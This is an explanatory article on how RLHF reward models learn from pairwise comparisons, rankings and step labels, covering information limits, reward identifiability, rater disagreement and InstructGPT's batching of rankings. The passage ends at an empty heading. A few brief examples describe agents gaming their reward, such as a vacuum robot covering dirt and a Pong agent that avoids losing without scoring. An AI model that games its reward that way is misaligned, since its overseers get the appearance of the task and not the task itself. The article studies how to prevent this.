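# Ranking many trajectories and labelling single steps: richer human feedback than pairwise preferences

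## Learning a reward from human judgements of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an artificial agent on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function by hand, which is hard to get right. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera registers no more dirt. The robot can earn that reward by covering the dirt up. People can recognise a clean floor even if they can't write a formula for one.

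Most systems that learn a reward from human judgements ask a person to choose between two pieces of behaviour. A person can also rank several pieces of behaviour, or mark single actions as good or bad. Both formats give more information per answer but take more work, so the practical question is how much a system learns for the same human effort.

### The agent, the rater and the loop

Picture a robot arm that carries a full cup of water towards a table. At every step the arm is in some *state* (the positions of its joints, the cup and the table) and takes an *action* (a small movement). Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. One run from start to finish is a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. The number of steps in it is the *horizon*, $H$, and a short piece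 of it is a *segment*. A state together with the action taken in it is a *state-action pair*. If a reward function $r(s,a)$ gives every pair a number, the *return* of the trajectory is the sum of those numbers:

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t, a_t).$$

The same terms apply to language models, where the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the trajectory is the whole response.

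With human feedback, nobody has the function $r$ written down. Training goes round a loop instead:

1. The current policy acts, and the system stores the trajectories.
2. The system selects some of this behaviour and puts a question about it, a *query*, to a person, the *rater*.
3. Supervised learning fits a *reward model* $\hat r(s,a)$ to the answers so far. The reward model is a learned function, usually a neural network, that scores behaviour in the rater's place.
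4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against $\hat r$, the improved policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

A reward model saves human time, because an agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could grade. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions and the reward model scored the rest. The drawback is that the policy trains on an estimate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device. The proxy is worst on behaviour that no rater has judged, so raters have to keep comparing new behaviour as the policy trains. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the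 start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Step 3 needs a link between a rater's choice and a numerical score. The usual link is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $\hat R(\tau)$ for the sum of the reward model's scores along $\tau$. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers $\tau^1$ to $\tau^2$ at

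$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\tau^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\tau^1)} + e^{\hat R(\tau^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\tau^1) - \hat R(\tau^2))}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

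Training adjusts $\hat r$ so that the rater's actual answers become probable. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all answered queries:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1)\big].$$

Here $\mu_1 = 1$ and $\mu_2 = 0$ if the rater chose $\tau^1$, $\mu_1 = 0$ and $\mu_2 = 1$ if the rater chose $\tau^2$, and $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1/2$ for a tie.

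Suppose the robot with the cup produces two trajectories of three steps each. Early in training, the reward model scores the steps of the first at 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 1.0, and those of the second at 0.4, −0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 0. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is therefore 0.73. But the arm spilled water at the last step of the first trajectory, and the rater chooses the second. The loss on this answer is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$, whereas the opposite answer would have given a loss of 0.31.

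Training now adjusts the scores, treating each as a free parameter. The slope of the loss is −0.73 with respect to every score in the winning trajectory and +0.73 with respect to every score in the losing one. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score of each winning step rises by 0.073 and the score of each losing step falls by 0.073. The first trajectory's scores are now 0.43, 0.13 and 0.23, and its predicted chance of winning has fallen from 0.73 to 0.64. The score of the step that spilled the water fell by the same amount as the score of each of the two harmless steps before it.

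Over many comparisons this evens out to some extent. Spills appear mostly in losing trajectories, while harmless steps appear in both winning and losing ones, so their corrections cancel. A neural network also shares its parameters across similar steps, so what it learns about one spill carries over to others. The reward model can learn which actions matter, but it does so from statistical patterns across many answers.

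The formula also assumes that a rater adds up the rewards in each clip and compares the totals, with some noise. Christiano and colleagues softened this assumption by supposing that raters answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when one clip is far better. Work by Knox and colleagues suggests that people judge a clip by how far its actions fall short of the best available ones, rather than by its total reward.

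### How comparisons of short clips became the standard

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences to two groups, one around Akrour and one around Cheng, who introduced the idea independently in 2011. Akrour's group later asked people to judge whole trajectories, in small problems where a hand-coded list of features could describe the behaviour.

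Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, extended the method to deep neural networks and switched to having raters judge short video clips. Raters watched two clips of one to two seconds side by side and chose the better one, called a tie, or said they couldn't compare the pair, in which case the system discarded it. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the Akrour experiments had, using less than ten times as much human time.

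On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human answers brought the agent close to the performance of reinforcement learning with the true reward, though each result with human raters came from a single run. Seven Atari games were harder, and with 5,500 human answers the agent made substantial progress on most of them. It never beat the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, from 900 queries that took less than an hour of an author's time.

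Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons of clips much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both kinds of feedback using an artificial rater with access to the true reward, which supplied either comparisons or each clip's exact total reward, so human inconsistency played no part. Comparisons still worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to fit. On Atari, where the experimenters had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

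Clip length was also a compromise. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, so the experimenters chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

The pairwise format carried over to language models. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on pairs of responses marked "chosen" and "rejected", and calls the pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". Reducing ratings to pairs sometimes discards information the rater entered. Anthropic's early work on its assistant Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but the reward model was trained only on which response the rater preferred, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*.

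### What one comparison leaves open

The rater's answer did not record why they rejected the spilled cup. The algorithm has to work out which states or actions led to the preference, which Wirth and colleagues call the temporal credit assignment problem. A single answer gives the Bradley–Terry loss little information about this, because the loss depends only on the sum of the step scores in each segment. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with five-step segments whose value is spread over the steps in four quite different ways. The totals are the same, so all four spreads fit the rater's answer equally well, but the policy usually trains on the scores of single steps, which differ from one spread to another.

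Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, examined how this freedom affects a standard reward model. On a simulated box-closing task for a robot, the model's scores were almost flat within each segment, while the true reward rose and fell. They explain this by saying that the loss stops separating two segments once the better one has the higher total. This slightly overstates a real tendency, since the push to separate them shrinks gradually (it is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5). The damage depends on the task. With 100 comparisons, the standard model led to success in 1.6% of attempts at closing the box, compared with 46.8% for a version that weighted steps by their similarity to one expert demonstration. On a lever-pulling task, both succeeded about 98% of the time.

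Shorter segments leave less ambiguity about which steps a judgement reflects, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats harder credit assignment as a drawback of asking about full trajectories. Shrinking the segment to one step would remove the ambiguity, but Christiano and colleagues needed significantly more comparisons to get the same result when they compared single frames. Taranovic and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the mismatch between fitting scores to whole segments and then using them one step at a time. Their method keeps the ordinary comparisons but updates the policy on whole segments. If they are right, some of the problem can be fixed without any new kind of label.

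The problem is starker for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the reward model usually produces one number, read off at the end of the response. A long solution with a single wrong step still gets only one score.

A comparison also leaves out how much better the winner was. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The choices alone do not reveal which preference is stronger. In principle, the Bradley–Terry model recovers strength from how often each response is chosen. If 73 answers out of 100 favour one response, the gap in score is $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that real datasets typically hold one answer per pair, which gives no frequency. Frequencies can also mislead. Nearly everyone will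 prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so Bradley–Terry assigns the two improvements the same size. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm working only from better-or-worse answers can always find the model its developer would most prefer.

### Four trajectories, three kinds of answer

Suppose the robot with the cup makes four attempts, A to D, of ten steps each. The true reward is +1 for a step that brings the cup closer to the table, 0 for a wasted step and −4 for a step that spills water. Neither the robot nor the reward model has access to this reward. The table entries for these three kinds of step are a plus, a zero and a minus, respectively.

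| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | − | + | + | + | + | + | + | 5 |
| B | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | + | 10 |
| C | + | 0 | − | + | 0 | + | − | + | 0 | + | −3 |
| D | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0 | + | + | + | 9 |

A careful rater watches the attempts and makes no mistakes. What the rater enters depends on the query.

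| Format | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which is better, A or B? | B |
| K-wise ranking, with K = 4 | Put A, B, C and D in order, best first. | B, D, A, C |
| Step labels | Is each step of A good, neutral or bad? | + + + − + + + + + + |

The rater answers a pairwise query with a single letter. The answer would still be B if the rater had instead compared B with D, which wasted one step, or with C, which spilled twice. Four attempts make six possible pairs, and a rater could compare them one query at a time.

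The *K-wise ranking* gives the order of all six pairs in one answer, and the Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to such rankings. The ranking places D between B and A but does not show that D is one point behind B and four ahead of A.

A *step label* is a judgement on one state-action pair, so labelling A takes ten judgements and labelling all four attempts takes forty. The minus at step 4 of A marks where the water spilled. A three-way scale like this one does not show that the spill lowers the reward four times as much as a good step raises it. In a language model's written solution, each column would be a line of reasoning, and the minus would mark the line with the error.

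## How much information each kind of label can carry

Information theory offers a common unit, the bit, for answers as different as a ranking and a set of step labels.

### Counting the possible answers

*Entropy* measures how uncertain an answer is before the rater gives it. If an answer $Y$ can take several values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its entropy is

$$\mathrm{Ent}(Y) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

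A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a draw from eight equally likely values has 3 bits, and an answer known in advance has 0. Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely, so an answer with $N$ possible values has at most $\log_2 N$ bits.

An uncertain answer need not be informative. A rater who tosses a coin is hard to predict and teaches the learner nothing about the reward. *Mutual information* corrects for this by subtracting the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who already knew the reward, written here as $\theta$:

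$$I(\theta; Y) = \mathrm{Ent}(Y) - \mathrm{Ent}(Y \mid \theta).$$

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), a study of robots that query people about their preferences, interprets the first term as the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer and the second as the person's own uncertainty about that answer. A useful query makes the first term large and the second small.

The second term is never negative, so no answer can carry more than $\log_2 N$ bits about the reward. Finding the ceiling for a format is then a matter of counting:

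- A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, which gives $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Allowing a tie gives $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits.
- A ranking of $K$ trajectories has $K$ candidates for first place, $K-1$ for second and so on, which makes $K!$ orders and $\log_2(K!)$ bits.
- Good-or-bad labels on $H$ steps form $2^H$ patterns, which gives $H$ bits.
- The question "where is the first error?" has $H$ possible places plus "nowhere", which gives $\log_2(H+1)$ bits.

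The table applies these counts to trajectories of ten steps.

| Answer | Possible answers | Ceiling (bits) | Trajectories read | Bits per trajectory read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pairwise comparison with ties | 3 | 1.58 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Best of four | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ranking of four | 24 | 4.58 | 4 | 1.15 |
| Ranking of nine | 362,880 | 18.5 | 9 | 2.05 |
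| Good or bad, whole trajectory | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First error | 11 | 3.46 | 1 | 3.46 |
| Good or bad, every step | 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Good, neutral or bad, every step | 59,049 | 15.8 | 1 | 15.8 |

A pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit of information, and a person has to watch two trajectories to make it. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) criticise it for this in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*.

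Raters have to make judgements as well as read. Ten good-or-bad labels take ten judgements, so they carry at most 1 bit per judgement, the same as a comparison. Rankings are similar. A rater who sorts nine trajectories by comparing two at a time needs at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, because 18 two-way answers can distinguish only $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ of the 362,880 possible orders. By this count, the richer formats reduce reading and the number of queries much more than they reduce the number of decisions a person makes.

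A ranking of nine also contains $9 \times 8 / 2 = 36$ pairwise comparisons, but it carries less than 36 bits because the comparisons overlap. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must also beat C, so the third comparison adds no information. Three pairs have $2^3 = 8$ patterns of answers, but no ranking can produce the two cycles (such as A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). The remaining six patterns carry $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits instead of 3. With nine trajectories, the 36 pairs have about 69 billion patterns, and only 362,880 of them are rankings, which is about 18.5 bits. A dataset that lists the 36 pairs as separate examples therefore overstates the information the rater provided by a factor of about two.

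The first-error format falls between a label on the whole trajectory and a label on every step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a version of it for written solutions to maths problems, with labels that stop at the first wrong step. These labels carry the same information as a single "correct" when the solution is correct, and add the location of the first mistake when it is not. Suppose half of all ten-step solutions are correct and a first error is equally likely at every step. The verdict on the whole solution then carries 1 bit, and the location adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 10 = 1.66$ bits on average.

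Because of these ceilings, a learner that needs $B$ bits to pin down the reward to the required precision must make at least $B / \log_2 N$ queries. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of this form for a program that learns to sort items into two classes, and tests the idea on telling positive words from negative ones. The simulated raters drew on real people's scores for each word, and the program chose which words to ask about. To reach 75% accuracy, it needed 1,310 plain labels, 468 answers when the rater picked the most positive or most negative of four words and labelled it, or 191 answers when the rater ranked four words and marked where the positive ones ended.

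These answers can carry at most 1, 3 and 6.9 bits. (The last is $\log_2 5!$, although the paper's table gives 4.3.) The number of queries fell by factors of 2.8 and 6.9, almost exactly in proportion. The match is encouraging, but the simulated raters ranked words using the same noisy scores they used to label them, so ranking four words at once never made their judgments noisier.

### Why real answers carry less

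An answer carries the maximum possible information only if the rater makes no mistakes and every possible answer was equally likely beforehand, and neither condition holds for long.

Take mistakes first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater picks the better of two trajectories 73% of the time when their returns differ by 1. Suppose the learner has no idea which is better. The answer has an entropy of 1 bit, but even someone who knew the better trajectory would still face an uncertainty of

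$$h(0.73) = -0.73\log_2 0.73 - 0.27\log_2 0.27 = 0.84 \text{ bit}.$$

The answer therefore carries $1 - 0.84 = 0.16$ bit about which trajectory is better, so about six such answers carry as much information as one error-free answer. When the returns differ by 3, the rater is right 95% of the time and the answer carries 0.71 bit.

Sorting a list reliably takes more than the lost information alone would suggest. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, prove that for a long list of $n$ items, with each comparison wrong with probability $p$, the number of comparisons needed is close to

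$$\left(\frac{1}{1-h(p)} + \frac{1}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}\right) n \log_2 n .$$

Without errors, sorting would take $n\log_2 n$ comparisons. The first fraction accounts for the information lost to noise, and the second for double-checking that every pair of neighbours is in the right order. The factor in brackets is 2.3 when 10% of answers are wrong and 7.8 when 27% are wrong. The proof assumes that the sorter can repeat a question and get an independent answer each time. A person who hears the same question twice may well make the same mistake again, so 7.8 is probably too low for human raters with that error rate.

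Noise also reduces the information in a ranking. Suppose four attempts have returns of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the learner knows these values but not which attempt earned which. If the rater follows the Plackett–Luce model, a full ranking carries about 1.4 bits, compared with 4.58 without noise. A comparison of any two of the attempts carries about 0.36 bit, compared with 1 bit without noise. The ranking therefore still carries as much information as about 3.9 comparisons and keeps most of its advantage, provided that people who rank four attempts at once are as accurate as they would be under the model.

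The loss is worst when trajectories are nearly equal. Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. A perfect rater's answer would cut the range in half, but a real user can't tell the two speeds apart, so the answer is close to random. In a pairwise format, the designer can avoid such questions by choosing pairs that people find easy to judge. In a long ranking, the rater has to answer them. Suppose a rater ranks nine responses, of which two are clearly good, two are clearly bad and five are about equally mediocre. If the rater puts the middle five in an arbitrary order, that order accounts for $\log_2 5! = 6.9$ bits of the answer but carries no information about the rater's preferences. The most information the ranking can carry drops from 18.5 bits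 to 11.6, and ten of the 36 pairs are noise that the learner can't distinguish from real preferences.

An answer also carries little information when the learner could have predicted it. If the learner is 95% sure that one trajectory is better, and that confidence is well calibrated, even a perfect rater's answer carries only 0.29 bit. If the rater is right 73% of the time, the answer carries only 0.03 bit.

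Step labels usually carry much less information than their maximum, because most steps in a competent trajectory are fine. If 90% of steps are good and errors occur independently, ten labels carry at most 4.7 bits instead of 10. A learner that can already detect the obvious errors gains even less. To get more informative labels, Lightman and colleagues showed raters solutions that the current reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer, so the model had to be wrong about at least one step in each. When they tested a similar selection rule with a large reward model in place of the human raters, the labels were about 2.6 times as efficient as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

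So the table isn't enough to determine which format is best for a given task. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) gives an example with two other kinds of feedback, comparisons and demonstrations (in which a person shows the robot what to do). In the small environment it describes, changing a few parameters switches which kind is more informative.

### Two rewards with the same returns

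Bits per answer measure how quickly a learner gains information, but not how much it could eventually learn from any number of answers of one kind. In a simulation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), demonstrations supplied a great deal of information at first and then almost none, while comparisons were slower but supplied more in the end.

Comparisons and rankings do not differ in this way as long as all raters share one reward. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that a ranking places A above B equals the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. With unlimited data on the same trajectories, rankings and comparisons therefore give the same probabilities and the same differences in score, so the only advantage of rankings is that they need fewer queries.

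Step labels can carry more information. Suppose the robot's task has two steps. It lifts the cup, either steadily or with a jerk, and then places it on the table or drops it. Here are two candidate reward functions, P and Q, with their values for each step in order.

| Attempt | Steps under P | Steps under Q | Return under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady lift, place | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 3 |
| Jerky lift, place | −1, 2 | 2, −1 | 1 |
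| Steady lift, drop | 1, −2 | 1, −2 | −1 |
| Jerky lift, drop | −1, −2 | 2, −5 | −3 |

P penalises the jerk when it happens. Q rewards the jerk, then subtracts a larger amount at the next step. Every attempt has the same return under both, so every comparison or ranking of whole attempts has the same probability under both, and no number of rankings can help the learner tell P from Q. A rater who labels the steps of the second attempt by their rewards enters "bad, good" if P is right and "good, bad" if Q is right, so one such answer is enough to tell them apart.

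This relies on the rater judging the reward of each step by itself. Raters may instead judge an action against the best one available, as Knox and colleagues suggest they do with clips. Under both P and Q, a jerky lift followed by the best continuation earns 1 and a steady lift earns 3, so the jerk falls short by 2. Raters who judge by this shortfall would call the jerk bad under both rewards, and their step labels could not distinguish P from Q. The labels would, however, directly identify the action to avoid, which is what the policy needs.

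The step from P to Q is an example of *potential shaping*. Assign any number $\Phi(s)$ to each state, with 0 for final states, and change the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and it equals 1 in the example. Each state's $\Phi$ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over a whole trajectory all the values cancel except the starting state's. In the example, the state after a jerky lift has $\Phi = 3$ and all others have $\Phi = 0$.

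In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove how much of the reward each of several data sources leaves undetermined, even with unlimited data. In their theorems, a *transition* is a state, an action and the next state, and a *fragment* is a stretch of trajectory of any length.

| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
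|---|---|
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with 0 at every starting state; rewards of transitions the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | As above, except that the starting states may share any one value |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| Errorless comparisons of whole trajectories | As for noisy comparisons, plus the overall scale, and possibly more |
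| Errorless comparisons of fragments | The overall scale and the rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, more |

The third row shows that P and Q can also be separated without step labels, by comparing a one-step clip of a steady lift with a one-step clip of a jerk. A rater would choose the steady lift 88% of the time under P and the jerk 73% of the time under Q. The full result requires clips of different lengths, because if all clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward of every step leaves every comparison unchanged.

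The table also implies that a rater who sometimes errs can be more informative than one who never does. If the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, how often the rater picks each option reveals the size of the gap between them, which a perfect rater's answers do not. Skalse and colleagues stress that other kinds of noise may not reveal the gap. Datasets with only one answer per pair also don't show how often a rater would pick each option.

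Failing to distinguish P from Q mostly doesn't matter for a robot that stays in the environment where it learned. Potential shaping never changes which policy is best, and under both rewards the best plan is to lift steadily and place the cup. Skalse and colleagues find that noisy comparisons, of fragments or of whole trajectories, determine enough of the reward to compute an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Errorless comparisons sometimes do not, because they reveal only the order of the outcomes. A robot may have to choose between a certain return of 1 and a gamble with equal chances of 3 and −3. The gamble averages 0, so the certain return is better. If the 3 were a 10, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the gamble would average 3.5 and be the better choice.

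The confusion matters when the environment changes. Suppose the arm is fitted with a stabiliser that keeps the cup steady after any lift. If the learned reward depends only on the state and the action, a jerky lift followed by placing the cup now earns $-1 + 2 = 1$ under P and $2 + 2 = 4$ under Q. A steady lift still earns 3, so a robot that had learned Q would start jerking the cup. Training never included a jerk that left the cup steady, and comparisons do not constrain the reward of a transition the agent could not reach. Step labels collected before the change would have ruled out Q if the raters judged each step by its own reward.

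These theorems assume unlimited data and raters who behave as modelled. Skalse and colleagues do not settle how much one can learn from a dataset of realistic size. That depends on the number of answers as well as their kind.

### When raters disagree

Comparisons and rankings can reveal the same information when all raters share the same reward, but not always when their rewards differ. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample in *MoPLEx* with four responses and two equally large groups of raters. In one population, the first group ranks the responses A, B, C, D and the second B, A, D, C. In another, the first group ranks them A, B, D, C and the second B, A, C, D. In both populations, half the raters prefer A to B, half prefer C to D, and everyone prefers A and B to C and D. No number of anonymous comparisons or rankings of three can distinguish the two populations. A single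 ranking of all four can, because it shows how the same rater orders both A and B and C and D.

Identifying more groups of raters requires longer rankings. Li and colleagues, adapting an earlier theorem, state that rankings of $2k-1$ items or fewer cannot always identify $k$ groups. In their synthetic test with three or four groups, a model trained on pairs did no better than chance at sorting raters into groups, while training on longer rankings recovered the groups. Shorter rankings are enough if a few unlucky combinations of scores can be ignored. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) shows that rankings of eight items can then identify up to six groups. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons don't determine the average reward of a mixed population either, so learning the average instead of identifying the groups doesn't avoid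 the problem.

When raters split evenly between two responses, each rater may be wavering, there may be two camps with firm and opposite views, or everyone may consider the responses equal and pick one because the form requires it. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many are collected. Letting raters decline to choose shows how many see no difference, which is more useful than the 0.58-bit increase in the maximum information per label suggests. Asking the same person the same question twice separates waverers from people with firm views, because waverers contradict themselves.

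## Training on rankings of several trajectories

Reward models learn from pairwise comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, but learning from rankings requires a formula for the probability of a whole order. Most researchers use the Plackett–Luce model, named for R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book on choice and Robin Plackett's 1975 paper on permutations.

### The probability of a whole ranking

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best of all $K$ trajectories, then the best of those left, and so on until one remains. At each choice, a trajectory's chance is proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is its score (for a trajectory of many steps, the sum $\hat R(\tau)$). If the rater's order is $\tau^1, \ldots, \tau^K$, with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_K$, its probability is

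$$P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2 \succ \cdots \succ \tau^K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \cdots + e^{s_K}} .$$

Suppose the reward model scores three trajectories, X, Y and Z, at 2, 1 and 0. The values of $e^s$ for each score $s$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. X comes first with probability $7.39/11.11 = 0.67$. Once X is placed, Y comes second with probability $2.72/3.72 = 0.73$, which leaves Z last. The ranking X, Y, Z therefore has probability $0.67 \times 0.73 = 0.49$.

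With two trajectories, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, and training works as before. The loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.72 here. Its slope is −0.33 for X's score, −0.02 for Y's and +0.36 for Z's, so a training update raises X's score, lowers Z's and barely changes Y's. As with a comparison, every step within Z gets the same correction.

Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014), in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*, give an equivalent description of the Plackett–Luce model that is easier to picture. The rater forms one impression of each item, equal to the item's score plus a random error, and sorts the items by impression. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly.

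The model makes the strong assumption that the odds between two items don't depend on what else the rater sees. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, X is $e^{2-1} = 2.7$ times as likely as Y to come first, whether or not Z is on the list. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) builds its ranking algorithms on this property. The algorithms split a large set of items into small groups, put one common "pivot" item in every group, and merge the results by how each item fared against the pivot. This works only if the pivot's odds against an item are the same whatever else is in the group.

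Near-duplicates break the assumption, and a language model that answers the same prompt several times may well produce them. Suppose half of all raters prefer a blunt answer A to a diplomatic answer B, and we add B′, which is B with one word changed. If all three have the same score, the Plackett–Luce model predicts that A comes first one time in three. But half the raters still rank A first, and the other half rank it last. Fitting the model to these rankings gives A a score about 0.25 below B's, although the raters are evenly split between them.

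### Splitting a ranking into pairs

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes two ways to train on rankings. One is to maximise the Plackett–Luce probability directly. The other is *rank-breaking*, which splits each ranking into its pairwise comparisons and trains on those with the Bradley–Terry loss. The ranking B, D, A, C of the four robot attempts becomes six pairs: B beats D, B beats A, B beats C, D beats A, D beats C and A beats C. The loss for one ranking is the average over its pairs:

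$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{j<k} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_j - s_k)}} .$$

The same method works when the rater orders only the top of the list, as *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) describes. A rater who names the best and second-best of nine responses supplies 15 pairs, because the best beats eight others and the second-best beats seven.

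Rank-breaking treats every pair as a separate answer, but all the pairs that involve A depend on the same impression of A. If the rater overrates A, then A wins too many of its pairs at once. When A, B and C are of equal quality, A beats B in half of all rankings, but in two thirds of the rankings where A beats C.

The table shows the effect for X, Y and Z. The middle column gives the Plackett–Luce probability of each order. The right-hand column gives the product of the three Bradley–Terry probabilities, treating the pairs as independent, as the rank-breaking loss does.

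| Order | Plackett–Luce | Three independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| X, Z, Y | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| Z, X, Y | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| Y, Z, X | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| Z, Y, X | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| A cycle (not a ranking) | 0 | 0.127 |

Rank-breaking assigns an eighth of its probability to cycles. But each pair taken alone still has its Bradley–Terry probability, so training on the pairs recovers the right scores when there is plenty of data.

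Hajek and colleagues also study a version that keeps the pairs independent by splitting each ranking into pairs that share no item. A ranking of nine responses then gives only four comparisons, and the other 32 are discarded. They prove that when each rater gets a random selection of items, this method, the full set of pairs and the full likelihood all come within a logarithmic factor of the best possible accuracy. Logarithmic factors and constants can still make a considerable difference to the cost of labelling.

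### How InstructGPT used rankings

The best-known use of rankings is InstructGPT, a family of language models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt in order to collect comparisons faster. Four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the roughly 33,000 training prompts for the reward model would yield between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

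Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, but a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training answers at the expense of new ones. A response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so one pass updates the model on the same text eight times. These reward models tended to overfit if they saw their data more than once.

The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single element of a training batch. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and a single update uses the loss averaged over all 36 pairs. Overfitting stopped, and both accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons improved a lot. Training also took less compute, because it needed only nine passes through the model instead of the 36 or more needed to process the pairs separately.

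The loss averages over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with nine ranked responses counts as much as one with four. This seems to underweight the longer ranking, which contains more information. Batching the pairs together prevents repeated updates on the same text but doesn't make the pairs less dependent.

### Full likelihood or pairs?

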